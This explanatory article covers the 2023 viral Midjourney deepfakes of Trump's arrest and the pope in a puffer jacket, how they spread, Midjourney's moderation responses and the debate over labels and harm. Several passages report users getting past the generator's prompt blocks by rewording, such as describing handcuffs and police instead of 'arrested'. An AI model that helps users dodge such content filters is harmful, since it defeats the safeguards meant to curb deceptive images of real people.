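# The fake Midjourney images of Trump's arrest and of the pope in a puffer jacket, March 2023

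## How the images were made and how they spread

In March 2023, millions of people on social media saw two sets of fake photographs of events that had not happened. One showed New York police officers wrestling Donald Trump, the former US president, to the ground. The other showed Pope Francis walking in a long white puffer jacket. Both sets came from Midjourney, a program that turns a typed description, called a prompt, into a picture. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, made the best-known Trump pictures and posted them under his own name. The pope pictures reached Reddit under a pseudonym, and a Chicago man who gives his name as Pablo Xavier says he made them.

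Synthetic media is pictures, video or sound that people make or alter with AI, whether or not they mean to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. The Trump and pope images both fit that definition, even though their makers describe them as jokes. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who shares it knows that it is false. A deepfake with an honest caption need not be misinformation, but it can become so once somebody copies it without the caption. This explains much of what happened with the Trump images.

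### Midjourney and its fifth version

In early 2023 people mostly used Midjourney through the chat service Discord, where a user typed a prompt and a bot sent back four candidate pictures. The program makes each picture from random noise, which Midjourney's *Seeds* compares to the static on a television screen. In generators of this type, a neural network trained on enormous numbers of captioned pictures removes the noise a little at a time, guided at each step by the words of the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce any number of variations. The network produces what usually appears next to what, and no step counts fingers or legs, which largely explains the mistakes described below.

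Midjourney released version 5 (v5) to paying customers on 15 March, according to Digital Trends' *Midjourney v5 language model update adds realism to human hands* (2023). It did not become the default until 30 March, so anyone who used it before then had chosen it. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* describes v5 as close to the prompt and more photographic than v5.1, which replaced it in May. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told users that v5 had a "much wider stylistic range", according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney v5 Creates Photorealistic Images and Even Does Hands Correctly* (2023). The native resolution rose from 512 by 512 pixels to 1024 by 1024. The designer Julie Wieland, quoted by TechSpot, found that most hands now had five fingers, whereas earlier versions had often drawn seven to ten. On 16 March, one Twitter user told people to be extra critical of political pictures.

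### The Trump pictures

Higgins posted his first trials that same day, but hardly anyone noticed at the time. The Dispatch found a Twitter thread of 16 March in which he tried to make "realistic news images" with v5, including a peace summit between Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin and an arrest of Trump. *Images Of Trump Arrest Are NOT Real Photos But AI-Generated Images* (Thompson, 2023) quotes him calling one set "an entirely fictional perp walk". A perp walk is the American police custom of leading a suspect past the cameras.

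On the morning of 18 March, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his own social network, that he would be arrested on 21 March. A Manhattan grand jury was then looking into a $130,000 payment from 2016 that was meant to keep Stormy Daniels, a porn actress, from talking about a sexual encounter that Trump denies. By that evening, before Higgins posted his thread, fake arrest photographs and a fake mugshot were circulating. O'Rourke (2023), in *These are not real photos of a Donald Trump arrest*, traced them to two Twitter accounts, one a parody of the activist James O'Keefe and the other a self-described "a.i. whisperer". The images drew hundreds of thousands of views. Snopes (2023) examined another fake from 18 March, in which three officers lead Trump to a car. The account that posted it, The Infinite Dude, falsely announced an FBI raid on Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, and gave no sign that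 the picture was synthetic, though it later posted an article explaining that AI had made it.

Higgins began that thread on Monday 20 March with the caption "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest." He told the Associated Press that he made several of the pictures with the prompt "Donald Trump falling over while getting arrested. Fibonacci Spiral. News footage" (*AI-generated images of Trump being arrested circulate on social media*, 2023). The first part of the prompt describes the event, the second specifies a spiral layout that photographers and painters use to arrange a scene, and the third specifies the visual style of a news camera.

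Higgins shared 50 images, according to BuzzFeed News. The early ones show officers chasing and grabbing Trump in the street, outside a building that resembles Trump Tower. After they spread widely, Higgins continued the story with images of Trump sobbing in court and then working out in the prison gym in an orange jumpsuit, sometimes with an orange tie. In the last part, which Higgins called "the Shawshank story" after the prison-escape film, Trump gets out through a tunnel and then eats burgers in what looks like a McDonald's. When Higgins asked for an image of Trump carving a key out of soap, Midjourney instead produced an orange Trump made of soap.

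He gave several outlets similar explanations for why he did it, though the tone varied. He told The Washington Post that he was "just mucking about" and thought perhaps five people would retweet it. He described the thread to AP as a casual demonstration of how good and how bad Midjourney was at real scenes. He told The Dispatch much the same, adding that he had not meant to deceive anyone, and told BuzzFeed News that he found the story amusing and intended no clever criticism. He gave these explanations afterwards, but the tests of 16 March support them, as does another series in which he showed Putin being arrested, tried and jailed.

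It is less clear whether he labeled the pictures well enough. The Dispatch thought that he had clearly presented them as artificial. Ars Technica (2023) wrote only that he "arguably" did so, through the words "making pictures" and later tweets about an "AI Trump world". The caption mentions neither AI nor Midjourney; he named the program when a commenter asked. At least one user suggested that he should have added a visible watermark, and one person who saw the images on 20 March wrote that they had taken them for real. Anyone who read the thread as far as the tunnel would have understood that the pictures were fake. But the clues were all in the thread, not in the image files, so a saved picture included none of them.

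On 21 March, the day Trump had predicted he would be arrested, Ars Technica reported that some of the images had 2.2 million views. Two days after the first tweet, the Post reported nearly 5 million views for Higgins's posts. Twitter counts a view each time a post is displayed on a screen, so these figures measure exposure. They exclude copies on other accounts and platforms.

On 21 March, an account called Buttcrack Sports posted some of Higgins's pictures with the words "BREAKING: Donald Trump was just arrested by New York law enforcement." The same day, somebody posted a screenshot of that tweet on Instagram with more of Higgins's pictures and a caption about what a time it was to be alive. Thompson traced this chain from tweet to screenshot to slideshow, and found that only the images remained from the original thread. An Instagram post that presented some of the images as genuine collected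 more than 79,000 likes, Lajka and Marcelo (2023) reported for AP in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*.

The Post found a more elaborate case on Facebook, where a blogger who described himself as a former infantryman shared one picture with a short news story he had written, in which "former President Donald Trump was arrested and escorted to federal prison". Higgins's caption had been about waiting for an arrest, but this story reported it as having happened. The blogger also wrote that the shocking image had quickly circulated on social media, which was true by then. His post had no warning on it, although fact-checkers had attached a "missing context" notice to a similar post from an account with about a third as many followers.

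Higgins did not make all the images in these posts. Someone else made another widely shared picture, in which five officers hold Trump by the arms, as AP reported at the time. Thompson declined to attribute one of the two images that many reposts paired together. O'Rourke describes a picture from 18 March with officers gripping the arms of a Trump in a blue suit and red tie, which sounds similar to the five-officer picture, but neither fact check connects the two. The Post's Facebook example may also involve the five-officer picture. The blogger wrote of officers holding both of Trump's hands, which would fit that picture at least as well as most of Higgins's.

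The pictures contained visible errors. In the first image of the thread, Trump has three legs and wears a police belt. Higgins told AP he had assumed people would know how many legs Trump has. In other images, the lettering on the uniforms is gibberish, and faces and hands are distorted. The earlier fakes from other accounts had similar faults. O'Rourke noticed missing fingers, a suit that changed color between two pictures of the same arrest, and a jumble of numbers behind the mugshot. RNZ's *Fake Trump arrest photos* (2023) pointed out that a synthetic picture Trump posted of himself on Truth Social was also missing fingers. Trump's face was more convincing. Higgins believed that Midjourney drew celebrities better the more famous they were internationally, presumably because it had trained on more photographs of them.

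When Higgins found himself locked out of Midjourney on 22 March, Trump had still not been arrested. The grand jury indicted Trump on 30 March, and on 4 April he surrendered in Manhattan without a struggle and pleaded not guilty to 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. The New York authorities did not take a mugshot. Full Fact's *Fake Donald Trump mugshots shared online*, which debunked a later set of fakes, noted that the first genuine mugshot came that August from Fulton County, Georgia, after his fourth arrest in five months by the BBC's count.

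### The pope in the puffer jacket

The pope pictures appeared on Friday 24 March, while the Trump ones were still going around. TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* relayed a BuzzFeed News interview in which Xavier, who was 31, said he had taken psychedelic mushrooms and was trying to think of something funny when he thought of the pope. His prompts named the fashion houses Balenciaga and Moncler, along the lines of "The Pope in Balenciaga puffy coat, Moncler, walking the streets of Rome, Paris". He thought the results were perfect. He posted them in a Facebook group called AI Art Universe and then on Reddit, where people could be expected to know the images were AI-generated.

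The Reddit post is on record independently of him. A user named trippy_art_special posted four pictures on r/midjourney, a forum for work made with the program, under the title "The Pope Drip" ("drip" is slang for stylish clothes). The post drew a modest response, with a little over 700 upvotes in two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Pope in White Puffer Jacket / Pope Francis Drip*.

Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico who uses the name skyferrori, tweeted the first of the four pictures of the pope on the evening of Saturday 25 March, without saying where it came from. He told Hyperallergic (*AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet*) that he meant it as a joke and had noticed that nobody had yet shared it on Twitter. People compared the pope to Rihanna at the Super Bowl. The model and author Chrissy Teigen tweeted the next day that she had thought the jacket was real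 and had not given it a second thought, a remark that Fortune (2023) and many others repeated. Twitter later labeled the image as AI-generated.

The pope image was a single picture, unlike Higgins's thread, and it spread further. Good Morning America reported more than 30 million views within about a week, across several posts. Ars Technica's *AI-generated puffy pontiff image inspires new warning from Pope Francis* (2024) reported that Alpuche's tweet alone had 28.1 million views and over 197,000 likes in January 2024. That is more than five times as many views as the Post reported for Higgins, though Alpuche's tweet had been up for ten months. Other users made versions with sunglasses or gold and white trainers, and some posts shared suggested prompts. Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* found that many of these posts acknowledged the pictures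 were fake, but others did not.

The picture of the pope has only small faults, none as obvious as a third leg. His right hand has an unnatural grip on an object that Hyperallergic could not identify and that My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket* took for a cup. The crucifix on the chain is crude, and the lenses of the glasses are warped. None of this is easy to see at a glance on a phone.

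Some people used the picture to attack the Catholic Church for lavish spending, and Xavier told BuzzFeed News that this made him feel terrible. He had grown up Catholic and had no ill will toward the pope.

### Who made the pope picture

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, wrongly attributes the pope picture to Eliot Higgins, who had no part in it. Its summary of *Incident 510* reads, "Midjourney developed an AI system deployed by Eliot Higgins, which harmed Pope Francis." An editor probably copied his name from *Incident 499*, on the Trump pictures, which correctly lists him in the same role. One of the five reports attached to the pope entry, a 2024 Ars Technica article, credits the picture to skyferrori.

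Ars Technica also wrongly credited skyferrori with using v5 to create the picture before posting it. The four pictures were on Reddit a day before his tweet, and Alpuche himself told Hyperallergic that he had shared something he found. He made the picture famous, which probably mattered more to what followed than who typed the prompt.

The evidence that Xavier made the pope image is fairly good but not conclusive. On 26 March, before his interview with BuzzFeed News came out, somebody on another Reddit forum claimed to have made the original, gave a prompt and complained of a ban. The name trippy_art_special also fits a man who says he makes "trippy art". However, he withheld his surname for fear of a backlash, and neither TheWrap nor the Chicago Tribune (2023), which interviewed him separately, mentions any check of his Midjourney account. Fortune called him the man who "claims" to have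 made the image. Some details also differ between reports. Popular Science's *Why an AI image of Pope Francis in a fly jacket stirred*, which drew on the BuzzFeed interview, calls him a construction worker. The Tribune calls him a utility worker and gives a prompt that mentions Paris but not Rome or Moncler. Differences of that size are normal when someone recalls a series of prompts he typed while on mushrooms.

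Xavier is the only source for the authorship, the exact prompt, the mushrooms and the earlier Facebook post. He told the Tribune that Reddit banned him shortly after his post went up, and the ban was blamed on the pope pictures in the complaint of 26 March. But a Reddit spokesperson told Hyperallergic that the suspension of trippy_art_special had nothing to do with the pictures.

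## What Midjourney did, and who should set the rules

In the eight days after Higgins began his thread, he lost access to Midjourney, and the company blocked the word "arrested" in prompts and ended its free trials. The lockout and the word block were probably responses to the fakes, but the end of free trials almost certainly was not, though news reports often treated all three as one response.

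### The lockout

Higgins told The Washington Post that he was shut out of Midjourney's server on Wednesday 22 March and that nobody told him which rule he had broken. He is the only source for this, so BuzzFeed News wrote that Midjourney "appeared to have banned him". The Washington Examiner's *Journalist banned by AI art bot for viral images of Trump* (2023) stated the ban as fact and said it came within 24 hours, although the lockout came two days after the first tweet.

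Midjourney did not answer questions from any of these outlets, or from Lajka and Marcelo at AP. There seems to be no public record that it ever explained the lockout or gave Higgins his account back. Holz replied to several reporters the following week, but the answers they printed are about free trials and moderation in general, not Higgins.

It is hard to tell which rule Higgins might have broken. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that the guidelines of the time prohibited adult content, gore and images that were "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive", but did not mention politics. An early copy of Midjourney's documentation, *MJ Docs*, also had a rule against images that could "inflame, upset, or cause drama", which is broad enough to cover the Trump pictures and many others. In any case, Midjourney reserved the right to remove people as it saw fit. Higgins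 did not complain, and told BuzzFeed News that he had probably been pushing his luck with the thread even before it went viral.

Something similar happened in May to Justin Brown, a video editor who used Midjourney to make images of politicians cheating on their wives. He called the series a warning about blackmail. By his account, relayed by Harrison Dupré (2023) in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*, Reddit moderators removed the pictures after they gained some attention, and Midjourney banned him almost immediately afterward without giving a direct reason. Midjourney had refused some of his prompts before but had never banned him. Both men lost access only after other people had noticed their pictures. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that Midjourney was reacting to publicity.

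### The blocked word

By 22 March, Midjourney was rejecting any prompt containing "arrested". The company did not comment on the change but, judging by the timing, the fake images of Trump's arrest almost certainly prompted it. Users complained on Discord that the word has many legitimate uses. One canceled a $50-a-month subscription over the ban, calling it stupid and the fake arrest pictures "totally inevitable".

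The block also did very little. The Verge's *AI image generator Midjourney stops free trials* (2023) reports that the prompt "Donald Trump being arrested" produced no picture, but "Donald Trump in handcuffs surrounded by police" produced the arrest scene anyway. The Decoder added that the block came too late, since millions had already seen the original pictures.

The complaints that the block was too blunt and that it was too narrow have the same cause. A word filter checks the prompt rather than the picture, and English has many ways to describe an arrest. Adding "handcuffs" and "police" to the list would have blocked more fakes, but also more crime-novel covers. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* made much the same point, and reported that Holz was promising a new moderation system that would keep the list short. In May 2023 Midjourney began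 using AI to judge each prompt as a whole. A user could then ask for a portrait of a world leader but not for a scene of that leader's arrest.

### The end of free trials

On Tuesday 28 March, Holz announced on Discord that Midjourney was "temporarily disabling free trials" because of "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". *Midjourney AI pauses free trials over abuse of service*, from the British engineering institution IET, gives the notice in full. The company then tried turning trials back on with "new safeties for abuse", found these were not enough, and turned the trials off again on Wednesday.

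"Trial abuse" can mean that people on free trials were making abusive pictures, or that people were abusing the free-trial offer. Stanley-Becker and Harwell (2023) took it in the first sense in the Washington Post's *How a tiny company with few rules is making fake images go mainstream*. They mentioned the notice just after Higgins's removal and wrote that it suggested "nonpaying users were mishandling the technology". This was a natural reading in a week of viral Midjourney fakes, and "safeties" does sound like a content filter.

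Holz said he had meant the "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images", according to Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*. The company was also short of GPUs, the processors that run the model, and the two problems together were slowing or stopping the service for paying customers. He told The Verge that the culprit was probably a viral how-to video in China. The "safeties" were meant to limit each person to one trial by requiring an active email address. TechRadar's *Midjourney didn’t flinch at fake Trump images* includes a shorter version of his explanation.

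Holz had an obvious interest in denying a link with the fakes, but the details support him. Free trials gave access only to version 4, which was then about five months old, while Higgins made his pictures with v5 on a $30-a-month subscription, so ending trials would not have stopped him. Somebody on a trial could still have made cruder fakes with version 4, so this does not prove the company's motive. But an email check also fits Holz's explanation, because it would help prevent duplicate accounts but would not stop deepfakes.

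The Verge, which had also blamed the fakes at first, published a correction on 30 March, and The Hindu attributed the pause to disposable accounts. Other reports still linked the pause to the fakes. *AI lab Midjourney pauses service after users generate realistic deepfakes of Trump* quoted Holz's notice but opened by saying the pause came "after users cranked out realistic deepfakes". The pause did come after the deepfakes, but the wording misleadingly suggests that they caused it. The error was still appearing in 2024. The Decoder had reported in 2023 that the decision had nothing to do with the Trump or pope pictures, but its later article *Midjourney launches web interface and restores free trial images* said the company had suspended free use after its images spread on social media.

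Tarantola (2024) reported in *Midjourney is now free for everyone* that the company had "temporarily" restored free trials on 21 August 2024, with 25 free images for each new user. By mid-2026, Midjourney's *Free Trials* page offered a limited trial only in niji·journey, a separate phone app for anime-style pictures.

### "Full Disney" or "full Wild West"

On the day he turned trials off for the second time, Holz told about 2,000 listeners on Discord that he was struggling to write rules for pictures of real people. He said there was a case for going "full Disney" and a case for "full Wild West", and that "everything in the middle", which is where Midjourney was, "is kind of painful".

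OpenAI's generator, DALL-E, was among the more restrictive. Its rules asked for "G-rated" content, and it blocked pictures of politicians, major conspiracies and major geopolitical events. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion was much less restrictive. The company had added some restrictions, but anybody could download the program and run it without them. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, held that users were responsible for whether their actions were ethical, moral and legal. Adobe took another approach with its new generator, Firefly, which it trained on licensed stock photographs it had selected. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, told the Post that this reduced the company's need to block individual prompts.

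Midjourney aimed for "PG-13" and let users depict Biden, Putin and Trump, but not China's president, Xi Jinping. Stanley-Becker and Harwell quoted a 2022 Discord post in which Holz said that "political satire in china is pretty not-okay" and that access for people in China mattered more than other users' ability to make satire. He also said that satire could endanger Chinese users and that money was not the motive.

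The AI researcher Henry Ajder objected that the ban would restrict Chinese activists at home and abroad, and that it was a double standard to protect Xi but not Western leaders. Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, also criticized the ban in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay,’*. She argued that because the ban applied to everyone, it made a Chinese restriction on speech a rule for users in the United States. She compared it with Zoom's decision in 2020 to shut down online Tiananmen memorials held by users in Hong Kong and the United States, a policy Zoom dropped after criticism. She also found Midjourney's ban paternalistic, since protesters across China had held up blank sheets of paper only months earlier and some of them might have liked to satirize Xi themselves.

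Holz's worry about safety had some basis. Midjourney shows users' prompts and pictures to others by default, so other people could have seen what a satirist in China was making. That risk was a reason to warn users in China or hide their work, but it didn't justify stopping a Canadian from making pictures of Xi. The ban also didn't work very well, since the Post's reporters found that the prompt "president of China" still produced pictures of him.

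McLaughlin's argument that powerful people most deserve mockery also applies to Trump. A generator that refused to depict any politician would have prevented the misleading arrest pictures, but also the pictures of the prison break and the burgers, which nobody could mistake for news. Any rule is hard to draw up because both the joke and the deception depended on the images looking like photographs.

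Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for new legal obligations on developers. He told the Post that they "should already be on notice" that they could be liable if their products directly enable reasonably foreseeable harm. Midjourney would have struggled to argue that the pictures were unforeseeable, since one of its own customers thought them inevitable. It would be harder to show that the company directly enabled the harm, because other people added the false captions. Liability would also push companies toward Disney-style restrictions, since a developer that pays for harmful pictures and earns little from satire has good reason to refuse both. And it would do little about copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

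The best argument for having outsiders set the rules may be how few people at Midjourney were setting them. The company had more than 13 million members in March 2023. Its website listed eight people in research and engineering, two in legal and finance, and about three dozen moderators and guides.

### From the 2024 block to the 2026 terms

As the 2024 presidential election approached, Holz told users that Midjourney was close to banning images of Biden and Trump for 12 months, and admitted that he made Trump pictures himself, according to Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*. In February 2024 Midjourney was the only maker of a leading image generator that did not join a voluntary industry pact against deepfakes that deliberately trick voters.

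Early in March the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests of four image tools. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of attempts overall, and Midjourney in 65 percent. Nover noted in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that one of the resulting pictures showed Trump in a jail cell.

By 13 March the block was in place. O'Brien (2024), in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, reported that AP journalists asked for an image of Biden and Trump shaking hands at the beach and received a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, then an abuse alert when they tried again. Holz called the measure temporary. He said he did not much care about political speech and did not want to spend all his time policing it. He also warned that determined fakers would find other tools, which they could tune to a particular person.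 Nover thought the company was taking the easy way out, which seems fair, because a company that blocks every picture of Trump does not have to decide which ones are satire.

The block did not always work. In June, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reported misleading images of Biden or Trump in 50 percent of its tests of Midjourney. In July, Engadget asked Midjourney for the president of the United States and got four pictures of Trump, who was out of office at the time. A description had got past a block on a name, as it had with Xi. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President*, which relayed Engadget's test, added that DALL-E, Firefly and the generators of Microsoft, Google and Meta would not depict either candidate.

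In December 2023, Midjourney told users not to mislead people about the nature or origin of an image, according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney ceases free trials as it unveils subscription plans*. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, keep that rule and forbid images for political campaigns or to influence an election. Its *Community Guidelines* also ban spreading misinformation, pictures of real people that could harass or defame them, and "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, a capture of the page from 11 September 2026, still shows the bans on misinformation and election images. Neither the terms nor the guidelines mention the block on Biden and Trump.

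Most of these rules depend on what the user means to do with a picture. Higgins would probably not have broken the ban on deception but might well have broken the one on inflammatory images. The account that reposted his pictures as breaking news would have broken both, but its owner may never have used Midjourney. The terms are written to bind even people who only distribute the images, but in practice Midjourney's main penalty is to close an account, which has no effect on someone who doesn't have one.

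### Labels and provenance data

These rules rely on users to be honest about where a picture came from. The alternative is to put that information in the picture or its file. A label is visible to the viewer, such as a caption, a mark in the corner or a notice from the platform. Provenance data records how the picture was made, and normally only software reads it. Some of it is metadata, a note attached to the file, which a screenshot doesn't copy and many platforms remove on upload. It can also be an invisible watermark, a slight pattern in the pixels. A watermark can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it, and it helps viewers only if somebody checks for it and tells them the result.

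In 2023 most of the visible labels came from the platforms, and they came late. Twitter users attached Community Notes, the site's crowd-sourced corrections, to some of the Trump tweets, and Meta's outside fact-checkers marked some copies "false" or "missing context". Shirin Anlen of the human rights group Witness told Lajka and Marcelo that an honest caption from the maker was not enough either, since "once you see something, you cannot unsee it."

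The European Union has since passed the AI Act, and Article 50 requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as that is technically feasible. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, though EU lawmakers agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December. The article also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with a lighter duty for evident satire and fiction. However, the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it probably would not have applied to Higgins, who made his images for fun.

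California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users, which presumably includes Midjourney. Since August 2026 it has required them to embed hidden provenance data in their images, provide a free detection tool, and offer users an optional visible label. From January 2027, large platforms must check for provenance data that follows a common standard and show users what they find.

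For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held five focus groups and then surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged true and false claims that came with either AI-generated or human-made images. As intended, labels made people less inclined to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people less inclined to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and false claims with human-made images became more credible when other images were labeled. People seem to have judged the claim itself by whether its image had a label.

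The effect of labeling the Trump images would have depended largely on the kind of label. Metadata would have been lost when somebody took a screenshot of the Buttcrack Sports tweet and put it on Instagram, if Twitter had not already removed it. An invisible watermark might have survived the screenshot, but it would have made no difference unless Instagram had checked for it. A visible mark across each picture would probably have helped most, because people seem mostly to have reposted the images unchanged. The Facebook blogger's story about a federal prison would have looked silly above a picture stamped "made with AI". Anyone set on deceiving people could still have cropped the mark out or used a copy of Stable Diffusion that never added one. If the survey is a guide, the unmarked picture would then have been a little more convincing if most other fakes carried labels.

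## Two readings of the episode: turning point or false alarm

How much these rules matter depends on how much harm the pictures did, and commentators already disagreed about that in the last week of March 2023. Some thought synthetic media had just deceived a mass audience for the first time and that worse would follow. Others thought the alarm was out of proportion, because the arrest pictures had deceived few people and the pope picture had deceived many about something trivial. Several writers held parts of both views.

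### A turning point

On 26 March, the internet culture writer Ryan Broderick tweeted that the pope picture "might be the first real mass-level AI misinformation case", according to Heah (2023) in *AI-Generated Pictures Of Pope Francis In Stylish Puffer Jacket Fool The Internet*. He added that it was "kinda cool to watch". He wrote in *Enter*, an issue of his newsletter Garbage Day, that the picture had fooled him too.

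The tweet's claim depends on the term "mass-level", because there had been political fakes before. The Washington Post noted that in the preceding weeks a faked video had seemed to show Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Republicans should not be allowed to vote, and the activist Jack Posobiec had tweeted a deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft. The pope picture stood out because it fooled people who thought they could spot a fake. Joel Golby, a 35-year-old Guardian writer who had considered himself immune, called it "the moment 'generation internet' finally got conned online". Newser's *Fake Pope Images May Be First 'Mass-Level' Dupe* (2023) repeated the line.

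Broderick worried mainly about incentives. A fan account for the singer Sky Ferreira made the picture famous, and its owner used the attention to promote her music and then to advertise light projectors and OnlyFans models. By Monday, r/midjourney was full of popes in other outfits, and Twitter users were searching it for believable pictures that might earn them retweets. Broderick conceded that people had long done the same with a photoshopped picture of a shark on a highway during a hurricane, but now anyone could make any number of such pictures in a couple of seconds. Still, he predicted a week of "alarmist stuff" from pundits and called it an "exercise in futility", since he doubted that anyone could do much about the problem.

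Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, had made a similar point about volume a few days earlier, after the Trump pictures. He told the Post that there had been a big advance in the ability to make "fake but believable images at volume", and that somebody who wanted to deceive could easily do this in a coordinated way. Volume can also make a fake more believable. People who see only one photograph of a former president's arrest might wonder why nobody else took one, but Higgins, working alone and for fun, produced enough pictures to resemble the work of a whole press pack.

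Gregory did not think that six-fingered hands made the technology much less disruptive. The people behind such a campaign, he said, might not care whether anyone believed in a particular event, because their aim could be "to undermine trust in all images". People who have never made a fake can also benefit from that distrust. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. A politician caught on a real recording can now say that a computer made it, and he only has to persuade the people who would like to believe him. Publicity about fakes increases this advantage, even when it debunks them.

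Angelo Carusone, president of the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters for America, told the Post that Higgins had supplied "the first visual collateral of Trump getting arrested, even if he's not", and worried that many people would keep this image in their minds whether or not Trump was indicted. On this view, a picture can affect even people who know it is fake, a claim that is hard to refute or test. Trump's surrender and mugshot later that year gave people real pictures to remember instead, but nobody seems to have measured which ones they remembered.

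Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Lajka and Marcelo that such pictures "add noise during crisis events" and make people more cynical. That same week, while Xi Jinping was visiting Moscow, people also shared a synthetic picture of Vladimir Putin kneeling to kiss Xi's hand, in a room that did not match the one where they had met. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs was more worried about fake pictures of people who are not famous, such as an ex-partner or a colleague. This is one of the better arguments for alarm, because newspapers are not going to fact-check those pictures.

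In The Verge's *The swagged-out pope is an AI fake* (2023), James Vincent argued that the episode was reassuring, because only certain kinds of fake seemed to work so far, but also frightening, because the technology was moving too fast for that to last. He thought the only safe prediction was that fakes would become more believable.

The pope was the most prominent person to take up the theme. He did not mention the picture in a speech about AI at the Vatican on 27 March, two days after it went viral, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. Ten months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, Francis (2024) described deepfakes as images that "appear perfectly plausible but false", and added in brackets, "I too have been an object of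 this". He called false stories that people believe and pass on as true "cognitive pollution".

Ars Technica connected Francis's remark to the puffer picture, although he did not mention a jacket. The connection is very likely right, but by then people had also made pictures of him riding a motorcycle and attending the Burning Man festival. His message was only partly alarmed. Francis called generative AI "a qualitative leap", but he first asked his readers to set aside "catastrophic predictions and their numbing effects".

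### A false alarm

Charlie Warzel, who covered the pictures for The Atlantic, thought the Trump episode was largely a pseudo-event, meaning something that happens mostly in the coverage of it. In his view, few people had believed the arrest pictures, but fear spread that others would. He attributed this fear to the third-person effect, the tendency to think other people are more easily misled than oneself.

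He cited *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023), which reports two surveys in Britain, both repeated in the United States, with about 300 people in each. In the first survey, participants rated how dangerous they thought misinformation was and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. On a seven-point scale, the British participants rated their own ability to spot misinformation at 5.1 on average and that of people in general at 3.5, and the American figures were similar. Overall, 77 percent thought that people in general were more vulnerable than they themselves were.

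The researchers then tested whether five attitudes, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous, went along with worry. The best predictor was the gap between people's opinions of themselves and of others, with a correlation of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Low opinions of strangers accounted for most of this link, since opinions of friends and family made no significant difference. In the second survey, people who worried more were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation.

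The correlations are modest. All five attitudes together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in worry, and a correlation cannot show that a low opinion of strangers causes worry. Altay and Acerbi also note that the gap doesn't prove bias, because some people who think they are harder to fool than average are right. They ran the surveys in early 2022 and asked about misinformation in general, so the results apply to the arrest pictures only by analogy.

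The third-person effect seems a good explanation of the reaction to the Trump pictures, where many people warned of a deception they had seen through themselves, but a poor one of the reaction to the pope picture, which Broderick, Golby and Chrissy Teigen all said had fooled them. If anything, Golby's article describes the effect wearing off. Warzel's view of the Trump pictures also has to account for the popular Instagram post that presented some of them as genuine. Some of the people who liked the post presumably believed it, though a like can equally mean that someone enjoyed the joke.

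Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research center in Florida, was also fooled and told his wife about the pope's outfit. He was still fairly calm about it. Mahadevan (2023) gave three reasons why the picture fooled people. The pope often dresses strikingly, so the jacket did not seem odd. Sharing the picture could do little harm, so nobody had much reason to zoom in. And it was not political, so no opposing side was eager to attach a correction, as happens within minutes when somebody tweets a falsehood about a politician.

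Based on the second and third reasons, he expected a large-scale, harmful event, one that "measurably disrupts real life", to be still some time off. He reasoned that a fake that could do serious damage would have high stakes and political enemies, so it would get the scrutiny that the pope picture had not. Meanwhile, he thought conspiracy theories, out-of-context videos and "stupid memes" were a much bigger threat.

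A reader replied beneath the article that no pope is apolitical, and that a luxury jacket, if real, would have affected the politics of the papacy. The posts that used the picture to attack the Church's spending partly support this. Francis himself wrote in 2018 that there is "no such thing as harmless disinformation", as Poynter (2025) recalled after his death. But critics of the Vatican's wealth already had plenty of material, and the picture probably changed few minds about the Church. A more serious problem with Mahadevan's forecast is that it relies on opponents being able to show quickly that a picture is false, as they could with an arrest in Manhattan.

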